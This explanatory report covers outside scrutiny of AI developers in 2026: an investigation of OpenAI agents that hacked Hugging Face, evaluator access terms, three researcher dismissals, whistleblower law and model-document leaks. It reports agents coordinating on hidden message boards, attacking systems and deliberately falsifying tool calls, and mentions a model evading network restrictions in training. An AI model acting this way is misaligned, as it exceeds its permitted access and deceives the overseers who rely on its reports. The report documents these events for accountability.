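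The evaluators agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

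OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators found gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, for two days each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample showed little about agents that saw the message board and did not attack. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, including some transcripts the investigators already had.

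The extra time let the investigators correct a mistake they might have published after a two-day investigation. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, to be a stage in a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually that of the agent coordinating much of the work.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for people to read in full in six days, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but did not rule them out. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They could not query the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too.

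OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the visit. It removed context about how the main model was trained and used, and allowed 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. According to the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from redactions noted in the text.

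Control over tone is harder to see than a redaction. Wijk and colleagues changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and they admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again affected their judgement. They stand by their findings, but readers can't tell how the report would have read without that fear.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation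 Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence.

The comparison is fair for the questions OpenAI excluded, but the terms did not produce a flattering report. Readers learned that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified on purpose, mostly as small experiments. The findings are strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but very weak evidence of whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

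### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for longer, with access closer to an employee's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing such arrangements. At the first level, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. Higher levels add time and access and reduce that reliance. At the fourth, auditors verify continuously and could detect a company trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

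In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

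The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. To prevent this, negotiators discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would be reasonable, but constant observation would be much more harmful, because few employees would criticise a safety decision while a colleague took notes.

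Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. The company is developing three tiers for evaluators in general:

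| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may challenge this publicly |
| Third, used by METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

The right to challenge a redaction publicly is probably the most useful term. METR cannot reveal the redacted text, but it can tell readers that the text mattered, as it did in its November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. A developer that redacts too much then faces some embarrassment.

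SecureBio has weaker rights. Anthropic says it wants to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with it. It may expand SecureBio's rights after the group finishes reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report. Until then, readers should treat a first-tier report as one the developer has approved. Anthropic also requires evaluators to be independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists owning shares in the developer and receiving funding from it as examples of disqualifying ties.

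The largest gap in METR's terms is that they exclude model architecture. Anthropic considers this subject especially likely to leak, which is plausible. But the dispute over Astra was about an architecture that might make a model harder to monitor, and METR's staff at Anthropic could not directly investigate a similar question.

OpenAI has published less about its terms. It says it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. In a pilot that METR reported on 22 October, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI redacted some of the findings. This test was much deeper than the July investigation in one respect, because it examined a safeguard that OpenAI was using.

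More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has also called for private interviews with staff and prompt publication. The interviews may matter more than any level of computer access, because an employee can tell an evaluator which file to ask for.

### Three dismissals

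Two weeks before Anthropic announced its terms for METR, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had argued for more outside scrutiny. Tomek Korbak worked on safety and had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment. OpenAI said in a statement on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

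The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Over the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that let models reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and also shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to speak to him.

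On 1 September The Information published its article about Astra's design. Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was investigating a leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

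The three researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak says a manager mentioned how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that this communication was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

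All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had uncovered more than the researchers described in their open letter, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

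OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what the rest of the misconduct was. There is no public evidence that any of them was the source for the article. Pachocki called the article "confused", so it is unclear how much accurate information the reporter had. The disappearing messages make it hard for either OpenAI or the researchers to prove whether a secret leaked.

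Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about which app to use without revealing any secrets, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more strictly because the researchers were inconvenient. The lack of written reasons and the changing explanation to Wang make OpenAI's account harder to accept. But the company had tolerated a lot of open dissent. In a post from 11 September quoted by The Standard, Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

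In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Free Press Journal reported that Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo left the same month, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he said he had given up shares in the company so that he could criticise it later.

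The dismissals may make OpenAI's evaluators less effective, whatever the company's reasons for them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening. Both have an interest in saying this, but anyone who had just watched security staff walk the company's contact for METR out of the building would understandably be afraid.

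### Whom the law protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent those disclosures. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

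The main weakness is the narrow definition of a covered employee, which includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices the same danger by chance may fall outside the definition, as would a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. This criticism seems right, because a company can identify its safety staff and keep a troubling result from them.

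Outside evaluators are not the developer's employees, so SB 53 does not protect them. Federal trade-secret law lets anyone reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This helps evaluators only a little, because a model can be very dangerous without anyone having broken a law.

The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect more people because they cover contractors as well as employees. They also protect people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act on a report.

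The three OpenAI researchers were probably covered employees under SB 53, given their work. Their messages to Greenblatt would not have been protected, because the law's list of recipients does not include outside safety researchers. Balesni's talk with a senior executive is more likely to be protected. The executive would need to have had authority over him, and Balesni would need to show reasonable cause to believe that there was a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult when the worry concerns models a company might build later. If he could then show that his warning about future designs contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

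### One message, several outcomes

Suppose an employee in California writes to an outside safety researcher that a design change will make her company's next model harder to monitor. The message alone may not show whether she has done anything wrong.

| Facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Her manager approved the text, and she sends it through a company account | Permitted |
| Her manager approved the text, but she sends it through an app the company forbids | A breach of the rules on channels, though no secret has escaped |
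| The recipient is working on an evaluation, and the agreement covers model design | Permitted |
| The same recipient finished that evaluation last week | A breach, unless the agreement still applies or she has separate permission |
| She adds how often the model repeats its layers, without permission | A breach, and possibly disclosure of a trade secret |
| She sends those details to the Attorney General instead, as a covered employee who reasonably fears a catastrophe | Protected |
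| She has the same fear but sends the details to the safety researcher | Still a breach, since the law does not name that recipient |

The recipient's role can change quickly. In 2026 Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist, then a contractor investigating OpenAI for METR, and later a METR employee. A message that was part of Korbak's job in the first half of August might have needed separate permission in September, even if it went to the same person through the same app.

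Developers could settle most of these cases in advance with a page of written rules listing approved contacts, approved channels and forbidden subjects. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, so they can check a short list instead of asking a manager for permission to discuss a problem the manager may have caused.

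## What happened when documents leaked before release

In the two best-documented leaks of AI model documents, the developer had put the file on a public server by mistake. Outsiders could read it without anyone breaking a promise of confidentiality, so clearer rules for staff would not have prevented either leak.

### What gets out, and by which route

The damage a leak can do depends mostly on what gets out.

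| What escaped | Example | What outsiders gain | Can they tell that it is genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished card | Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Final results, a little early | Yes, once the official version appears |
| A draft announcement | Anthropic's post on Claude Mythos, March 2026 | Plans and claims that the company may still change | Partly, because a real draft can differ from the final text |
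| Model outputs | Text that people attributed to Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A few samples of the model's work | Hardly ever |
| Access to the model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The capability itself | Yes, by using it |

People need access to a model, not just a description of it, to use it to break into computers. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

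How a document leaks affects how far readers can trust what they see. A document found at a public file address or in a badly configured publishing system is exposed in full. A tester or an insider chooses what to pass on, and a journalist may have to withhold the document to protect the source. For example, The Information's readers had no document to check when Pachocki disputed its article on GPT-6 Astra.

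A leak can also involve more than one route. One member of the Discord group either worked for an Anthropic contractor or was one himself; the accounts are unclear. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic can vet its contractors, but it has much less control over what hackers find at another company.

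### Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025

Google's leak lasted a few hours. The times here are in UTC.

- At 11:11 the Internet Archive saved a copy of the model card from Google's file server. The X user cheaty posted a screenshot of the test results, the card's address and a link to an archived copy, according to BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025).
- By 12:16 Google had removed the file. Someone then uploaded a mirror of Google DeepMind's card, with a note predicting that the real release would make it out of date within hours.
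- Later that day prices for the model appeared in AI Studio, Google's site for programmers, and Google announced the launch. timkellogg.me's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) preserves a thread that followed all this as it happened.

Google most likely published Google DeepMind's model card a little early by accident, as one commenter on the forum Hacker News said. In a second discussion of the card, another commenter noticed that the file's title contained "External Model Card", that day's date and "v2", so Google evidently meant to make it public that day.

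BGR warned that the scores were not official until Google released the final card. The launch graphic showed the same scores for Gemini 3 Pro as the leaked card: 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), 91.9% on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles).

The safety results in the copy also match those in Google DeepMind's official card. In both, the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. These results triggered Google's early warning for hacking ability, but Google judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold.

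The two versions differ in a few places. The copied version lists "tool-use data" among the material for the later stages of training, while the official version mentions reinforcement learning data instead and omits tool use. Google also changed its finding on harmful manipulation, from saying that the model "did not near" the alert thresholds to saying that it "does not reach" them. The official wording is weaker because a model could come close to a threshold without reaching it.

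Google may have had a good reason for the change, such as a late result, or may have edited the sentence only for style, because it used "near" as a verb. It is also unclear when Google made the change. The official card now covers Deep Think, an optional mode that spends longer on difficult problems, and compares its safety results with the "original" assessment, so Google has revised the card since launch. The card has no change log, so a reader with only the official version would not know that the sentence on manipulation had ever been different.

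On the day of the leak, readers introduced more errors than the leak itself did. One Hacker News commenter asked an AI to fill in scores for a stronger version of GPT-5.1 and posted 61% for GPQA Diamond, far below the 88.1% in Google's table for GPT-5.1. Another accused Google of comparing its model with weakened versions of competitors' models, until someone quoted Google's statement, in its note on methods, that it used competitors' high-reasoning results where it could. People would probably have made the same mistakes after the launch, but Google's staff could have answered them by then.

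### Claude Mythos, March 2026

Anthropic's leak lasted longer and involved a document that the company had not finished.

- On 13 March, Anthropic staff created a draft post about the new model and made their last edit, according to a technical account on a personal blog, iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*.
- On 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that outsiders could read the draft. Anthropic closed public access to the store of files, and Fortune published two articles that night.
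- On 27 March, what appeared to be the full text circulated online, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell.
- On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced Project Glasswing.

Anthropic stored the text and pictures for its website in a content management system. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that every file uploaded to the system was public unless someone marked it private. No page on the website displayed the draft, but anyone who knew how to query the system could request it without logging in.

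iter.ca identifies the software as Sanity and offers a more specific theory. Anthropic's staff may have marked the post as published inside the system before the website had a page to show it on, and somebody watching the system for changes may have noticed. The blogger inferred this from how the software works, so it could be wrong. The blogger also asked Claude to try querying the system, and Claude retrieved the stored text of Anthropic's own website. Nolan had pointed out that AI coding tools make this kind of exposure easier to find.

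Anthropic first deleted the draft, but the system kept old versions, and anyone could still request the page as it stood on an earlier date. The blogger emailed Anthropic about this at 10 p.m. on 26 March and got a reply nine minutes later. The next morning, the blogger found that the company now required a login for all access.

Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Most seem to have been logos, banners and unused pictures for old posts. A few were more sensitive, including a PDF about a private retreat for European chief executives at an English manor and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Some coverage described the leak as "nearly 3,000 internal documents", which makes it sound much larger than it was.

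Accounts differ on who found the files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, writes that Alexandre Pauwels and Roy Paz, of LayerX Security, separately located and reviewed the documents. In her other article, she says Fortune asked Pauwels to assess them. Quartz credits Nolan with identifying the exposed data and says both researchers assessed it at Fortune's request. Perhaps one person found the files and the others then located them independently to check. This matters because the draft may have been readable for thirteen days, and if several people came across it on their own, others who never told a journalist may have done so too.

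### Two names for one model

The draft existed in two versions that differed only in the model's name. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the first used Mythos and the second Capybara. The second version had the new name in its title and main text, but its subtitle still used Claude Mythos. Both versions gave the same reason for the name, that it evoked the connective tissue between ideas, although this explanation does not suit Capybara, the name of a large rodent.

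The Decoder concluded that Anthropic was choosing between two names for one model, which fits the evidence well. Some readers thought there were two models, and Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, described Capybara as a separate, higher-tier system. Part of the confusion came from Anthropic's text, which also used the name Capybara for a new class of models above Opus, until then Anthropic's largest.

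Anthropic quickly confirmed that it was testing a general-purpose model with early customers. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model was the most capable the company had built and that it brought advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in setting up the publishing system. It denied that Claude or any of its other AI tools had caused the leak, and said the files did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture.

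None of the statements Fortune quoted repeated the draft's boldest claim, that the model was far ahead of every other in hacking ability. Anthropic described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". That was partly fair, because the company had not settled on a name, but the draft already had headings and a publication date, and nobody had edited it for almost two weeks.

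### What the system card bore out

Twelve days later, readers could compare the draft with the system card that Anthropic published.

| | Draft, last edited 13 March | System card, 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mythos or Capybara | Claude Mythos Preview |
| General ability | Much higher test scores than Claude Opus 4.6 | A large jump over Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Hacking | Far ahead of any other model | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself |
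| First users | A small group, to give defenders a head start | A small group of partners, for cybersecurity only |
| Wider access | Gradual, through Anthropic's interface for programmers | No general release |
| Reasons for holding back | Hacking ability and high running costs | Mainly hacking ability |

The draft's claims about the model's abilities were broadly right. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects outside tests that support the claim about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model solved 73% of its expert-level exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. In the institute's 32-step simulated attack, the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

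The most interesting difference is cost. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that the model was very expensive to run and that the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. In the card's overview of the release decision, Anthropic explains the restriction by the model's hacking ability and does not mention cost. Both reasons can be true, but the leaked draft better supported anyone's suspicion that the restriction also suited Anthropic commercially.

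Anthropic's staff wrote the leaked draft for publication, so the leak doesn't make it more candid than a published announcement. The draft shows that the company was planning by mid-March to present the model as dangerous, but an internal memo would be better evidence of what staff privately believed.

The draft was also a poor substitute for the card. Press accounts of it mention no findings like the model's attempts to get around network restrictions during training. In the card, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but higher than for earlier models. Readers who relied on the leak would have learned that hackers might use the model, but would have had little reason for concern about the model's own behavior.

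### The supposed Fable 5 card and the leaked outputs

On 9 June 2026, people passed around a file that they said was the system card for Claude Fable 5, though others doubted it. Anthropic's official card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has the same date, which soon settled whether such a card existed. There seems to be no reliable account of how the file got out or how closely it matched the official card.

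A genuine document can contain errors that make it look forged. The first version of the official card used some British spellings, such as "behaviour", which is odd for an American company, and labelled charts in three sections "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anthropic corrected both errors two days later. A sceptic could have cited either as proof of a fake, just as the leftover subtitle in the Capybara draft might have looked like a hoaxer's mistake. Anyone comparing a leaked copy with an official card needs the launch-day version, because later corrections can make an exact copy look wrong.

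Some people also claimed that month that early testers had leaked outputs from the new model. Anthropic's launch announcement confirms that customers had early access to Fable 5 and ran their own tests, so a leak was possible. No good source establishes that any particular output came from the model.

Model outputs are harder to authenticate than documents. Screenshots are easy to edit, and models from the same family can write very much alike. Even Anthropic credited a quotation in the Mythos Preview card to the wrong model. A genuine output would still tell outsiders little, because a tester is likely to share the most impressive answer out of many. If a model writes a brilliant proof once in 50 attempts, outsiders who see only that proof can't tell that the other 49 attempts were worse.

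### Help to attackers and rivals

The effect of a leak is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the same information had first come out at launch. Google's leak revealed the information hours early, and Anthropic's revealed it twelve days early. For information the company published anyway, the leak can have caused only what happened sooner or differently because it came out early.

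Neither document probably gave attackers practical help. The draft identified no flaw in any program and described no method. At most, criminals could learn from it that AI was becoming very good at finding flaws, and Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both said something similar about models they released in February. On 7 April, Anthropic published much more, including examples of flaws the model had found.

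The best data on attacks in this period comes from Mosk, who studied public records of software flaws. He compared the companies that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies, which did not. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the first group's flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. The number of exploited flaws did not change, although the companies with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws overall.

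This is reassuring about Anthropic's programme, but it is only indirect evidence about the leak. If the draft had encouraged attackers everywhere, attacks on both groups would have risen, and comparing the groups would not have shown it. Mosk also uses the launch as his dividing line, and no method based on monthly figures is likely to separate the leak's effect from that of a much bigger announcement twelve days later.

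Unauthorized access to a model is more serious than a leaked document. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group had reached Mythos Preview, China already had too. He gave no evidence for this, and the only observed breach was by a small group that reportedly did no harm. His broader point is still sound, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and each additional person made a leak more likely. A launch would not have given attackers the same access, because Anthropic had no plan to open the model to everyone.

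Rivals gained very little from the Gemini card. They saw Google's scores a few hours early, too late to change a model or much of their advertising. They also learned that something called Google Antigravity existed, which the public found out at the launch. The leaked copy gives a little more detail about the training data than the official card, such as the mention of tool-use data, but nothing that would have surprised a competitor. One Hacker News commenter wrote that if the numbers were true, OpenAI was probably done and Anthropic too, but that was a guess based on Google's results, not on their having leaked.

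The Mythos draft revealed somewhat more to competitors, including that Anthropic had finished training a larger class of model that was expensive to run and especially good at hacking. Twelve days' notice might help a rival plan its marketing or launch date, but it is not long enough to build a comparable model. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI had already completed the first stage of training for its next model, codenamed Spud, so the leak can hardly have influenced that model's design. There is no public evidence that any developer changed its plans because of the draft.

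### The fall in cybersecurity shares

The clearest observed consequence was a sharp drop in the shares of the largest American cybersecurity companies. Fortune published its articles late on Thursday 26 March, New York time, and the shares fell the next morning.

Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform, published a report with share prices from less than two hours after the market opened. ShareCompare (2026) ran the same report, dated 27 March. Digital Today, a Korean news site, gives earlier prices from Zerohedge, a less reliable source. Kumaresan's article appeared in the late morning. *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%* (Nath, 2026), published on Saturday, summarised Friday's losses.

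| Time on 27 March | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | −6.0% | −4.6% | −4.7% | Digital Today |
| 15:15 GMT | −5.4% | −5.5% | −5.6% | Hargreaves Lansdown |
| About 15:38 GMT | −5% | −5% | −6% | Kumaresan |
| Reported the next day | About −6% | About −6% | About −6% | Nath |

Shares in smaller companies also fell, with Tenable down 8.3% and Netskope down 6.3% at 15:15 GMT. A fund that holds many cybersecurity shares lost 4.5%, according to Nath.

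Part of the drop had nothing to do with Anthropic. ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026), an automated summary and so a weak source, puts the fall in the S&P 500 that day at about 1%. If that is right, the three large companies did about five percentage points worse than the market, and the fund did about three and a half points worse. The timing makes the leak a very plausible cause of most of that gap. The companies fell together overnight, and the reports contain no other explanation.

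People disagreed about why the news should hurt these companies. Digital Today gave the usual explanation, that AI companies might take customers from security firms. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) linked the fall to Claude Code Security, a tool for finding flaws in code. But Anthropic had announced a tool of that kind in February, and cybersecurity shares had fallen then too. The bank Berenberg pointed out that the functions under discussion were not new in principle. According to Kumaresan, the investment bank Stephens argued that a model like Mythos might increase cyber threats and so would not reduce the need for security.

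Investors might have sold anyway if they had first heard of the model on 7 April, when Anthropic announced it with a list of partners that included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. That announcement, however, presented the two companies as users of the model and not just as its victims. The leaked draft described the threat, but press accounts do not mention any partners' names. This is probably the best example of a leak doing harm that a launch might have avoided, because investors traded on news of the threat without knowing about the partnerships.

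Prices from a single day cannot show whether the harm lasted. Later in April, Ramaswamy argued in *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* that it was a good time to buy both stocks, but this was an opinion about their value and did not measure how far they had recovered. Judging the lasting effect would require following the prices from before 26 March until some time after 7 April and subtracting the movement of the wider market.

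The leak also gave anyone who found the draft a chance to profit unfairly. If it was readable from 13 March, they had up to ten trading days to bet against cybersecurity shares before Fortune's readers knew about it. There is no evidence that anybody did this, but a developer's confidential document can be worth a lot of money even to people who own no shares in the developer.

### An earlier debate

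Both leaks started public discussion early, a benefit that defenders of leaks often cite, but little of that discussion was about things that would help people judge the risks.

The two Hacker News discussions of the Gemini card had 318 and 84 comments. Much of the conversation was about benchmark scores, prices and whether Google had overtaken its competitors. Commenters paid far less attention to the card's safety table, which included the early warning for hacking ability. Without the leak, the official launch a few hours later would presumably have led to the same conversation.

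The Mythos leak gave the public twelve extra days to discuss a model with serious implications for computer security. Press coverage started at once, but the official reaction that Mosk describes came after the launch. In mid-April, Reuters reported that Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank, had warned the chief executives of the largest banks about the model, and that the Bank of England was testing the risks to the financial system. Fortune had written about the model two weeks earlier, but thezvi says many senior officials were still surprised by it in April.

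The public evidence suggests that the system card and the list of partners made powerful people act, when a leaked draft without test results had not. This supports publishing proper documentation early, since a short official notice in March would have been easier to take seriously than an unfinished blog post. However, officials may have started preparing quietly after the leak, and a private warning from Anthropic would not show up in the press.

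### Changed plans and lost trust

Neither leak clearly changed a release. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on the date in the title of the leaked file.

Anthropic's plans changed between the draft and the launch, from gradually wider access to no general release. The most important part of the plan predated the leak, since Anthropic already intended in the draft to start with a small group and give defenders a head start. Mosk's figures support this, because the number of flaws that the partner companies disclosed nearly doubled in March, when they already had the model. Anthropic's stated reason for the change, the model's hacking ability, is plausible, but outsiders cannot check what the company would have decided if Fortune had not contacted it.

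The leak might also have affected the launch date. Anthropic could have launched sooner to replace rumours with an official account, or later to prepare for more attention. The draft contained a publication date, which would help show whether the plan changed, but neither of Nolan's articles gives it.

Claims about trust are the hardest to test because nobody seems to have measured it. The leak was embarrassing because Anthropic had left its own files open when it was about to warn the world about computer security, and its first attempt to remove the draft failed. Anthropic also accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, which makes it difficult to say how much any one incident hurt its reputation. Similar accidents are fairly common. Nolan recalls that Apple exposed the names of new iPhones on its website in 2018, hours before announcing them.

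Customers do not appear to have left because of the leak. The Glasswing partners went ahead with the launch twelve days later, and IBM joined on 19 May, after the Discord group's access had also become public. They may still have been concerned, since large companies may have decided they needed the model despite any concerns about Anthropic's website. The Discord group gave them more reason to worry, because Anthropic had promised to keep the model away from people like its members, while the leaked draft was going to become a public announcement eventually.

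## How leaked documents should be handled

Anthropic learned from a journalist that outsiders could read its draft post on Claude Mythos, and from a blogger that old copies were still readable after it deleted the draft. Neither had promised Anthropic to keep anything secret. People in that position have to decide what to read, whom to tell and what to publish, and the law only partly covers these decisions.

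### The finder

Someone who finds a confidential file on an open server should tell the owner straight away, even if they think the public ought to see the document, because only the owner can fix the security flaw and other people may find it too. If the file shows serious wrongdoing and the owner might destroy it, the finder could first save a copy and talk to a lawyer or an official, but this should delay telling the owner by hours rather than weeks.

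The blogger at iter.ca handled this well by telling Anthropic first and explaining the method publicly the following week, after it had stopped working.

People who find a leaked file need to read enough of it to see whose it is and how dangerous it would be in other hands. One copy is enough as evidence. Downloading all of the nearly 3,000 files in Anthropic's store would have added nothing to the warning, and some of them concerned private matters. Finders should never try passwords they come across. According to *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026), an unsigned legal analysis, the federal anti-hacking law does not apply to people who download code from a public registry without access restrictions. Someone who logs in with another person's password cannot use that argument.

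On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced this on X at about 4:23 a.m. Eastern Time, and by mid-morning developers had extracted the code and were sharing it. If Shou had told Anthropic privately first, the company might have withdrawn the package while few people had it. Others would probably have noticed soon anyway, because a 59.8-megabyte file in such a popular package was easy to notice.

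After the owner has closed the leak, the finder must still decide whether to reveal the document's contents. Silence is a reasonable default for someone who found it by chance. The public interest justifies disclosure if the document reveals a serious danger that the people at risk cannot otherwise learn about, or shows that the developer has misled them about such a danger. Embarrassing plans and impressive test scores do not justify disclosure.

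### Whether a leaked secret is still a secret

Information stops being a trade secret once the people who could profit from it generally know it. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner* (2004) is a useful guide to when that happens online. DeCSS, the program at issue, defeated the copy protection on DVDs and appeared on the internet in October 1999. The film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and hosts in November, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December at least 118 web pages had displayed the program or linked to it, and about 93 still did. After the industry sued, people handed out copies at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

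The court reversed an order barring Andrew Bunner, one of many people who had reposted the program, from publishing it. An order to protect a secret is pointless once the secret is out, and the judges did not want to make the general public liable for repeating something just because everyone knew it had a dubious origin. But they added that a secret can survive online publication that is "sufficiently obscure or transient", and that the person who first took it may still owe damages. They were also reviewing a preliminary order, with limited evidence.

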